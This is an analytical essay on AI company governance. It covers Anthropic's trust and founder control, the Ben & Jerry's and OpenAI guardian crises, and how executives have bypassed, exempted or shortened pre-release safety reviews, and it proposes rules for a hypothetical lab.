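The founders' majority also lets them choose the three directors whom the trust does not elect. Because the trust controls a majority of seats, Anthropic is exempt from some Nasdaq rules, including the one that requires an independent committee to nominate directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the company is using that exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee.

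### Who can change the trust now

In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. The employees would vote with their Class E stock, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. The charter and trust agreement that Anthropic filed with its prospectus set the exact rules.

If that reading is right, the trustees can't block a change to the trust themselves, but four of the seven founders can by withholding the Class F vote. Employees can also block a change if they hold enough votes, and how many they need depends on the threshold for Class E stock. If a change required two-thirds of the employees' votes, employees with just over a third could block it. If it required a simple majority, they would need half.

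Delaware law would normally give the trust more protection. A company's board must approve an amendment to its charter before stockholders can vote on it, and a class of stock votes separately on an amendment that would damage its special rights. The four directors the trust elects could therefore refuse to propose a change, and the trust could vote down any change that was proposed. A failsafe works only if the company's documents provide a way around these protections, such as terms written into the stock from the start.

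Public investors have much less power than the original failsafe would have given them. Each founder also owns Class A shares with about 1.6 per cent of the total vote, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the founders together have about 11.2 per cent on top of the Class F share's 50.1 per cent. Everyone else has about 38.7 per cent. The table shows what these holdings would mean under hypothetical thresholds for approving a change by general vote.

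| Share of the general vote needed | Can the Class F share block it alone? | Extra support the founders would need if they voted together |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Yes | None |
| Two-thirds | Yes | 14 per cent of everyone else's votes |
| 85 per cent | Yes | 61 per cent of everyone else's votes |

Outside investors cannot reach even the lowest threshold without the founders' votes. When a large partner sells its Class N stock, the stock generally converts to voting Class A stock, but this only divides the remaining 49.9 per cent of the votes among more shareholders.

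The power to remove the trust's protection has therefore moved towards the executives the trust is supposed to check. That may be better for safety than leaving it with outside investors. The founders left OpenAI together in 2020 and have pledged 80 per cent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But each founder's holding was worth roughly $20 billion at the offering price, so each would still keep about $4 billion after the pledge. Even a founder who cares only about charity has a reason to want a high share price, because the pledged shares would then fund more charitable work.

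The founders' control will end eventually. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems the Class F and Class E stock for no payment. Until then, a shrinking group of founders can keep the full 50.1 per cent, and if only three remain and a majority still decides, two people control it.

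Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after the transition. The board will also split into three groups whose three-year terms end in different years. An investor who won every contest would need two annual elections to gain a majority of the seven seats, and could not gain one while the trust elected four directors. The trust would then be much harder to overrule than it is today. But the founders expect AI to become extremely powerful within a few years. If they are right, the trustees will face their most important decisions while the founders and employees can still overrule them.

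### Who can enforce the arrangement

Even an unamended trust agreement is weak if nobody can make the company follow it. As Sharma noted, outside stockholders can enforce it only if they have held at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year. If only Class A stock counts, that is about 750 million shares, worth more than $60 billion at the offering price. Someone who bought shares in the offering could not qualify before November 2027. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion, but Mowshowitz reports that they receive Class N shares, which wouldn't count toward a threshold based on votes.

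Without the holding period, an activist investor could buy a large stake because Anthropic's caution had depressed the share price, and immediately sue to influence the trustees. The rule blocks suits by short-term investors with a commercial motive, but also by most stockholders who might want to defend the trust.

Suing over the company's wider duty to the public is much easier. Stockholders need 2 per cent of the stock or $2 million worth, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, and they can pool their shares. At $83 a share, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. But winning would be difficult, because directors are protected if they made an informed, disinterested decision and considered investors, the public benefit and the people affected. Courts have also issued very few rulings on such companies. Directors who released the example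 lab's model after weighing all three interests would probably be safe, even if they weighed them badly.

The filing also allows for the possibility that someone who does not share Anthropic's mission could acquire the Class T stock. The Standard reports that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. Those provisions specify what directors must consider, but the new holder could choose a majority of the board.

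### Ben & Jerry's, 2000 to 2025

The long dispute between the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's and its owner, the consumer goods group Unilever, is the best evidence of what happens when nobody can remove a mission guardian. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) traces its history. Fried, a Harvard law professor, had served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

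Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The founders had built the brand around progressive causes, and Unilever agreed to let it have its own board. Independent directors controlled that board and chose their own successors. They could overrule Unilever to protect the "social mission" and "brand integrity" of Ben & Jerry's, while Unilever kept control of operations and finance. For about two decades, the two sides settled their conflicts in private.

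In July 2021 the independent directors, led by their chair, Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licence, because they thought selling ice cream in Israel was inconsistent with the company's social mission. Opponents boycotted Ben & Jerry's and Unilever, and several American states sold Unilever securities. An activist investor intervened, Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth.

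Unilever could not dismiss the directors of Ben & Jerry's, who had tried to end sales of its ice cream in Israel and the territories under Israeli control. Instead, in 2022, before the old licence ran out, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream there permanently. The licensee had previously needed the consent of Ben & Jerry's to renew, so the directors lost the power to end the sales later. The two sides fought three legal cases, one of which was still under way in May 2026. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream businesses into a separate company.

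The agreement gave each side control over part of the business, but whether to sell ice cream in Israel was a question of both social mission and operations, so each side could claim authority when they disagreed. An AI company could create the same problem by letting reviewers decide "safety" and executives decide "deployment", since a decision to release a model involves both.

### OpenAI, November 2023

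OpenAI's nonprofit board also chose its own members, and investors in the company it controlled could not remove them. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Fried and Reiter think the directors acted at least partly because they believed OpenAI's safety mission required the dismissal, even if it wiped out the investors.

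Neither OpenAI's investors nor its staff had a vote on the decision to remove Altman. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and to employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and brought him back. Many had money at stake, because OpenAI had been planning a sale of employee shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

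The directors could legally have refused to reinstate Altman, but they might have been left running a company with almost no staff. They agreed to his return within five days. Only one of the four who had dismissed him, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board, and Altman regained his seat in March 2024. Several of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start companies that could compete with it, according to Fried and Reiter.

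About nine in ten employees had in effect overruled the board, though no rule gave them that power. A review body at the example lab could face the same pressure if it blocked a model that the value of everyone's shares depended on. Even if its members' contracts made them impossible to dismiss, the scientists who tested and ran the models could still resign.

The case differs from a safety veto because the directors had dismissed a chief executive rather than refused to release a dangerous model. They also gave the staff little explanation. Employees who supported Altman might have reacted differently if the directors had cited a specific test result. Written reasons might not have saved the decision, but they would have let employees judge the danger for themselves.

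### The case for a kill switch

Fried and Reiter conclude from these events that a company takes a serious risk when it installs guardians whom investors cannot remove. Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, because a company needs money from investors, help from commercial partners, and the goodwill of founders and employees who own shares. On this view, guardians who get in the way will feel pressure from all of them and gradually give in.

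Fried and Reiter add that guardians may do too much. Investors can reward managers for higher profits because profit is measurable, but nobody can pay a trustee according to how much humanity has benefited. Guardians who choose their own successors also answer to nobody else. They can pursue an unusual view of the mission at great cost to investors and still set the mission back. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble". They don't count harm to investors as a failure by itself, because guardians are supposed to sacrifice some profit.

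Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever billions and ended up making permanent the sales they opposed. OpenAI's directors endangered the whole company and lost their seats, and safety-minded researchers left. As of May 2026, Anthropic had avoided a similar crisis. Fried and Reiter suggest that this may be because a supermajority of stockholders could remove its trustees, a power they call a kill switch. Trustees who know that investors can remove them have a reason to object only in serious cases, and investors have a reason to tolerate those objections.

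Their argument assumes that investors can overrule the trust. After the offering, outside stockholders could no longer win a general vote, and on Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees now hold that power. The new arrangement may still stop trustees who threaten to destroy the company, but it does much less for a pension fund that thinks the trustees and the founders are both giving away too much profit.

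### What three companies can show

Fried and Reiter found only three companies where guardians could override investors and the mission conflicted sharply with profit from the start. They excluded Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because the mission-driven bodies that control them have no investors to override. They also excluded Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk because the goals of the foundations or trusts behind them fit well with the interests of the companies' investors.

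Two of the three companies had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a crisis. The third, whose guardians investors could remove, did not. This pattern is weak evidence for a general rule, because if two of the three companies had been picked at random to have a crisis, there would have been a one-in-three chance of picking those two.

Anthropic's trust has also had less time to fail. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI went about four and a half after it first took outside investors in 2019. At that rate of two crises in roughly 26 years of operation, a company would have a 79 per cent chance of getting through its first three years without one. Ben & Jerry's arrangement, for example, would have looked like a success in 2003. Anthropic's trust is about three years old and did not control a majority of the board for all of that time, so the lack of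 a crisis is weak evidence that the failsafe works.

The two failures also had other possible causes. Unilever and the Ben & Jerry's directors had overlapping powers and no agreed way to settle a dispute. OpenAI's directors surprised their staff and explained themselves badly. A removal power might have helped in either case, but so might an independent arbitrator at Ben & Jerry's or better preparation at OpenAI.

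It is hard to tell whether the guardians harmed the mission at OpenAI, because nobody knows what would have happened if they had done nothing. The researchers might have left anyway. Their new companies might make AI development safer by spreading careful methods, or more dangerous by adding competitors. At Ben & Jerry's the harm is clearer, because the sales continued on terms the directors liked less than the old ones.

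Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose irremovable guardians in future. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do much good, because rivals without guardians would take the profitable opportunities that those companies refused. They do not claim that irremovable guardians always fail, and they don't know whether society is better off with such guardians at OpenAI.

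### Would removable guardians give way?

Trustees who can lose their jobs for refusing may not refuse when it matters most. Fried and Reiter accept that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little. The size of this effect depends on what the trustees expect to happen.

Let *V* be the value of stopping a particular release, *F* the value of the influence the trustees would have over later releases, and *q* the chance that a refusal leads to their removal. Assume that if they are removed, the release goes ahead and they lose their later influence too. Refusing is then better than giving way when:

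(1 − *q*)*V* > *qF*, or *V*/*F* > *q*/(1 − *q*)

If *q* is 10 per cent, the trustees should refuse whenever stopping this release is worth at least a ninth as much as all their later influence. At 50 per cent, stopping the release must be worth at least as much as that influence, at 80 per cent four times as much, and at 95 per cent 19 times as much. Trustees who follow this rule can sincerely care about safety and still give way repeatedly, because each time they are saving their influence for a worse case.

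This restraint serves Fried and Reiter's purposes as long as the trustees are most likely to be removed over trivial objections. A Ben & Jerry's board that expected to be dismissed over the Israeli licence might have looked for a compromise. But blocking an AI model that could earn tens of billions of dollars gives investors, founders and employees the strongest reason to remove the trustees. If the most dangerous models are also the most profitable, *q* will be highest when the trustees most need to use their veto.

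Who holds the removal power therefore matters as much as the percentage they need. At Anthropic, the trust is a stronger check on investors than on the founders. Four founders who shared the trustees' fears could protect a refusal to release even if every outside investor opposed it. But if four founders wanted the release and enough employees agreed, the trustees would probably lose.

The formula may exaggerate how readily trustees would give way, because their refusal could still have an effect after they were removed. If five respected trustees lost their powers a week after refusing a release, regulators, customers and journalists would want to know why, and the attention might delay the release. That depends on the public finding out, so trustees would have more reason to maintain a refusal if the company had to announce such a change before it took effect, with their objections attached.

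OpenAI's crisis also weakens the case for making guardians impossible to remove. Its directors had as much legal protection from removal as possible, yet they gave way within a week. If the staff and the main investor can force the guardians out by threatening to leave, a formal removal power may only change how the guardians are defeated. An orderly vote with published reasons would have been better for OpenAI than five days of threats, even if the same people had ended up in charge.

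### A removal rule for the example lab

The example lab can deal with much of Fried and Reiter's worry by giving its reviewers a narrow job. The Ben & Jerry's directors had to protect a "social mission", which could include almost any political question. The lab's reviewers can only block a model, and only on safety grounds, so they cannot dismiss the chief executive or announce a boycott. They could still block too many models, but the lab's directors can already override any particular veto.

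Because the directors can override a veto, they don't need a quick way to remove reviewers. If an override takes seven votes and a separate majority of outside directors, dismissing a reviewer for poor judgement or changing the reviewers' powers should take at least seven votes and the same separate majority. A smaller vote could be enough to dismiss a reviewer for fraud, serious illness or a hidden conflict of interest, provided that an outside lawyer confirms the facts. Disagreeing with the directors about a model would never count as misconduct.

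A dismissal should also leave existing vetoes in place. New reviewers should need new evidence or safeguards to lift one, just as the chief executive does to ask for a second override vote. Any cut to the reviewers' powers should apply only to models whose training begins at least six months after the cut. The directors would then gain nothing on the blocked model by replacing the reviewers, and would still have to win the override vote they were trying to avoid.

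The lab should let its mission guardian, or another body outside management, choose replacement reviewers. It should also stagger reviewers' terms and limit each person to one long term, so that none of them has to please the directors to be reappointed. If the guardian leaves a seat empty for more than two months, the remaining reviewers could fill it.

These rules would sometimes keep a bad reviewer in office for months. The lab can tolerate that because each reviewer has only one of seven votes, and seven directors can still release a model that the whole review board has wrongly blocked.

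## Avoiding a veto without overriding it

The removal rule would stop the example lab's directors from replacing reviewers to get a blocked model released. But a chief executive can avoid the veto without replacing anyone, most simply by not sending the reviewers the model. Since 2022, people at or close to the leading AI companies have described several such bypasses. Much of what outsiders know comes from former employees, some of whom testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

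### Releasing a model without review

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public could use them. In 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, told The New York Times in 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did not have the board's approval, according to a reprint in NZ Herald.

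Microsoft disputed this. It had told Semafor in 2023 that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", and in 2024 its spokesman Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article.

Microsoft has since changed its account. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says the company confirmed using GPT-4 after The New Yorker published an investigation in April 2026. The investigation reported that OpenAI had advised against the test, that Microsoft went ahead anyway, and that nobody told OpenAI's leadership at the time. The advice therefore presumably came from less senior staff. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which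 Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, raised the Indian test when she testified in Musk's lawsuit. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that she objected because the company needed to set strong precedents before its models became more powerful, although she did not think this model was very dangerous. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI. That comparison is a fair point about Musk, but it doesn't address her complaint about the missing review.

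Some companies defend early tests on the public. Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi said in February 2023, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," a remark that NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes and criticises. Small trials can reveal problems that testers miss, which is a reason for reviewers to approve them quickly, with conditions, though the people in them are still members of the public.

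To catch this bypass, a lab needs a rule that no outside user gets access to a model until the review body has approved it in writing. The rule must also bind partners, because Microsoft could run the model on its own service, and no lock on OpenAI's computers would have stopped the test. The example lab could write the rule into its contract with every partner that receives a copy, and reserve the right to withdraw the copy if the partner breaks the rule.

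### Declaring review unnecessary

A lab can also keep its review process but decide that a particular model doesn't need review. In a video deposition shown at the trial in May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not have to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth, according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

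Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and confirmed that what he was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing." She called it a "misalignment" between the two men. Her testimony shows that she didn't believe Altman's claim, but not whether he invented it or misunderstood his lawyer. She also said her criticism of Altman was entirely about management.

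Musk's lawyers used evidence from her and other former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman's side attacked Musk's motives in response, and Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. Murati now runs a competing AI company too, although she gave her evidence under oath. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May (Gioino, 2026, *Harvard Law*). His claims concerned OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about the safety board.

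The dispute arose because somebody other than the board could apparently declare a model exempt. A better rule would let only the review body grant an exemption, after reading any legal advice for itself. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly does this, because the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model needs review when that is unclear. But the chief executive, whom Murati accused, can still make decisions without the group, so the protection is incomplete.

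An undefined label such as "frontier model" can have the same effect as an exemption, depending on who applies it. Obsolete reported that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, explaining that it was "not a frontier model". A few months earlier, the company had released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web, and published its safety report weeks later. That report did call Deep Research a frontier model. These decisions concerned public reports, and OpenAI may have reviewed both products internally.

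### Shortening the tests

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, went through safety tests. But according to Sun Journal, three people said some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through a new testing protocol to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. The Decoder put the testing time at one week, and Fortune (2024) put it at nine days.

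OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. An unnamed member of the testing team said they had completed all the tests on a compressed timeline, which was "just not the best way to do it". The company also held back the model's new voice features for further safety tests. Nobody has shown that OpenAI released a dangerous capability because of the haste.

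A year later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. According to Obsolete, OpenAI called its practices "really rigorous" and suggested the description was unfair. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons.

A short test affects the veto because the reviewers will seldom block a model on suspicion. Suppose that testers need 14 days on average to get the first dangerous answer out of a dangerous model, and that they are equally likely to succeed on any day they haven't yet succeeded. The chance of finding the danger within *t* days is then:

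P(found) = 1 − e^(−*t*/14)

The reviewers would find it 47 per cent of the time in nine days, 63 per cent in the two weeks that the example lab allowed, and 86 per cent in four weeks. After nine days without a dangerous answer, they would have learned very little. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities.

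OpenAI has a reasonable case for faster testing. It releases models more often than it used to, and automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks, so the number of days alone is a poor measure of the quality of testing. The example lab could instead list the tests that its staff must finish on the final version of the model, with a minimum period for those that depend on human persistence. Only the reviewers could shorten the list or the period. If these requirements weren't met by the launch date, the lab would delay the launch.

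Even a long test would leave much to judgement. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023, said in her deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry", so no clear-cut safety test exists. She thought the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge. Reviewers need the power to ask for more time partly because nobody can write a perfect list of tests in advance.

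### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended postponing the next day's launch of Challenger. They feared that the rubber rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen in the cold and let hot gas escape. On the coldest previous launch, the seals were at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas got past some of them. The engineers advised against launching at any lower temperature.

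NASA managers on the call sharply challenged the recommendation, but one of them, George Hardy, said he would not launch against the contractor's advice. This in effect gave Thiokol a veto, and NASA never overrode it.

Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and its staff talked for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund had presented the engineers' recommendation earlier that evening, but he and the other three managers now agreed to support the launch. No working engineer took part in that decision. Thiokol then returned to the call and recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off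 the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

The presidential commission on the accident, led by William Rogers, concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at NASA's urging and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected.

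The engineers' evidence was weaker on the night than it looks now. They discussed the flights on which the seals had suffered damage, and one of those had launched in warm weather, so cold did not seem to explain the problem. The commission also counted the flights without damage, and found that seals had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of 20 flights at 66°F or above. In a 1996 book on the decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat damaged seals as normal, and that the managers were following procedures they thought were sound, not knowingly gambling with lives.

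On Vaughan's account, a rule about who votes might have helped, but a rule against bad faith would not have. Before anyone tests the model, the example lab should name the people who may vote on its release, and only those people should be able to lift a block. If reviewers change their minds, the directors should receive both the original decision and the new one, with the reasons for the change. The lab should also let reviewers deliberate without managers in the room, since a private meeting is dangerous mainly when the most powerful people in it want a particular answer.

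A vote can narrow in this way without anyone losing a job. The chair decides for OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, so the group could recommend a release even if every other member objected. OpenAI says it will document the group's decisions and reasoning, but does not promise to record how many members disagreed.

### Loosening the standard

Under the conditions described earlier, OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that such a release may make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Holding one company's product to a strict standard then protects the public less, while the burden on that company's users stays the same.

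Critics of such clauses worry that the least careful developer will set the standard for everybody. Suppose a rival's safeguards stop half of all requests for help with a weapon, while OpenAI's stop 99 per cent. If OpenAI's fell to 60 per cent, they would still be more protective than the rival's. The condition that no change may meaningfully increase the overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself, while it is losing customers to the rival.

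The framework also contains a less visible version of the same argument. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what other developers have released. The framework does not attach the clause's conditions to this judgment, so a rival's model could influence an ordinary recommendation without OpenAI announcing that it had lowered its requirements.

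The Safety Advisory Group recommends changes to the framework and the chief executive or a designee decides on them, as with model releases. Obsolete reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was generally happy with the 2025 update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models that it had specially trained for risky subjects such as bioengineering. The update also strengthened some rules, for instance by making the ability to speed up AI research a separate category.

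Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy a pledge to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Under the version that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research on the most advanced models.

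This argument has some force, because a pause by one company doesn't stop its rivals. But the pledge was most valuable in a close race, where it no longer applies. A company that expected to keep its lead would have had little need for it. Another concern, which Chris Painter of METR raised with TIME magazine, is that danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm if there is no fixed point at which the company must stop. The new policy requires the company to publish regular risk reports, which give outsiders more to read than the pledge did, but the reports don't by themselves stop development.

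Under the previous rules, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which could not block them. Removing the pledge for all future models, partly because of what rivals were doing, therefore required only that the board consult the trust. The trust must now consent when a single Risk Report relies heavily on what rivals are doing.

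### Why a high threshold makes a bypass more tempting

A chief executive who wants to release a blocked model can ask the directors for an override or look for a way round the vote. Asking becomes less attractive as the number of votes required goes up. Let *B* be what the release is worth to him, *P* the chance that an override would pass, *d* the chance that somebody catches him avoiding the vote, and *C* what being caught would cost him. If the bypass always gets the model released, he does better by asking only when:

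*dC* > (1 − *P*)*B*

The table shows how large the penalty must be to keep him honest if he is sure the model is safe and expects the directors to judge it as accurately as in the earlier calculation.

| Votes needed, out of nine | Chance that the override passes | Penalty needed if he is always caught | Penalty needed if he is caught one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 9% of *B* | 34% of *B* |
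| 7 | 74% | 26% of *B* | 105% of *B* |
| 8 | 44% | 56% of *B* | 226% of *B* |
| 9 | 13% | 87% of *B* | 346% of *B* |

Under a seven-vote rule, if he has a one-in-four chance of being caught, he must stand to lose slightly more than the whole release is worth to him. Under a unanimity rule, he must stand to lose about three and a half times as much. A company may have no penalty that large, since it can do little worse than dismiss him.

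A higher threshold could increase the number of dangerous models released. Raising the requirement from six votes to seven cuts the share of wrong overrides that pass from 2.5 to 0.4 per cent. The lab would lose that benefit if the change also led the chief executive to avoid the vote for slightly more than 2 in every 100 dangerous models that the reviewers had blocked. For a rise from seven votes to eight, 4 in every 1,000 would be enough to cancel the benefit.

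This argument is about incentives, and there is little evidence for it. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft is known to have needed a supermajority to overrule the Deployment Safety Board, so a high threshold can't explain the Indian test or the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI seems to have compressed its tests of GPT-4o simply to meet a launch date. Closer examples come from the Endangered Species Act, where the special law for the Tellico dam and the national security exemption of 2026 both made the Committee's five-vote requirement irrelevant.

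The calculation is still a reason for the example lab to fix its controls against bypassing reviewers before it raises the vote threshold. If the lab can't detect a release that avoids the reviewers, requiring eight votes will mostly restrain a chief executive who would have asked for permission anyway.

### Which remedies would work

The most effective single remedy is probably to block releases by default until the review board signs off. The example lab could set up the computers that serve its models to run a new version for outside users only after the board has approved it with an electronic key. The lab could then break the rule only deliberately, not by forgetting to ask. A purely written default is weaker, because the Deployment Safety Board was already supposed to review models before release.

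If silence blocks a release, reviewers can stop a model by never voting. OpenAI's refusal to let its advisers "filibuster" points to this problem. A deadline can solve it if missing the deadline sends the decision to the directors, who would still need the usual number of votes to release the model. In Sahoo and colleagues' proposal, silence instead counts as approval, which rewards anyone who can delay the committee. The lab should also let staff switch off a model or restrict its use without sign-off, since a rule meant to prevent harm shouldn't delay a safety fix.

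A default only works if it covers the right systems and changes. The 2025 framework applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to significant changes in how people can use an older model, such as publishing its weights. It also covers agents that can do substantially more than earlier ones, even if only employees use them, and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large jump in ability. But no one can know that a jump is unexpectedly large until someone tests the update. Under the framework, OpenAI ordinarily assumes that a model derived from one below the High threshold needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in ability.

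The example lab could define when a review is due by events that anyone can check, rather than with words like "frontier". A review would be due whenever the lab changed a model's weights, gave it a new tool or opened it to a new group of outside users, including a partner's customers. Most of these changes would be harmless, and a full review of each would overwhelm seven reviewers and lead everyone to treat approval as a formality. One reviewer could therefore clear a minor update within two days based on automated tests, and any other reviewer could call for a full review.

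Direct access to test results helps when managers control what reviewers hear. Murati could check Altman's claim by asking the lawyer. The officials who approved the Challenger launch never heard from Thiokol's engineers, and the engineers themselves had not assembled the complete flight record. At OpenAI, employees can request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. They would learn from a summary that a review took place, but it might leave out the answers on which the graders and the product team disagreed.

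The example lab's testers should send their full results to the reviewers and the product team at the same time, along with a list of the tests they did not finish. Reviewers will need staff who can interpret thousands of model answers. Giving reviewers the full results also creates a security risk, because the results may include working instructions for an attack. The lab can limit this risk by having reviewers read the most dangerous material at the lab, but the chief executive should not decide which material that is.

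These rules can be enforced only if somebody who notices a breach is able to report it. Kokotajlo had already left OpenAI when he described the Indian test, and the people who described the hurried tests of GPT-4o asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. OpenAI now lets any employee report a possible breach of its framework and promises to investigate.

An incident in October 2026 shows how hard this protection is to judge from outside. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, and said a thorough investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers published a letter to the company's leadership arguing that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. *OpenAI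 whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep the company's pause on its models until independent oversight existed. Both descriptions of the dismissals could be true, because a company has to protect its secrets, and employees may hesitate to report a danger if the evidence is secret.

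The lab can reduce that conflict by naming an outside person, such as a lawyer who works for the mission guardian, and letting employees show that person any document without breaking their contracts. California's SB 53 already protects certain safety employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. The law also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so employees can report a skipped review much more easily if the framework promises that review. If the review is only an unwritten custom, an employee would first have to show that skipping it created a serious danger.

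The remaining remedy is to require the same vote to change the rule as to override it. If the lab needs seven directors and a separate majority of the outside directors to release the blocked model, it should need the same votes to raise the limit on the weapons test, grant a waiver or narrow the list of things that require review.

If the higher threshold applied to every amendment, a bad rule would be very hard to repair. Tests for AI models go out of date quickly, and a minority of directors could keep a useless one in force for years. The lab could let five directors tighten a standard at any time, or loosen it for models whose training starts at least six months later. The higher threshold would apply to any change that loosens the standard for a model already in training or under review. People will argue about whether a replacement test is stricter or looser than the old one, and the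 reviewers should settle those disputes.

Equal thresholds would have made little difference at Anthropic if its directors broadly agreed that the pledge should go, because a supermajority protects a rule only while enough people still support it. The example lab could also require the consent of its mission guardian, which Anthropic's rules did not. OpenAI's committee has similar outside support, because its authority rests partly on agreements with two states. But Jesse Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify those agreements. OpenAI would at least have to explain its reasons to officials who don't own any of its shares.
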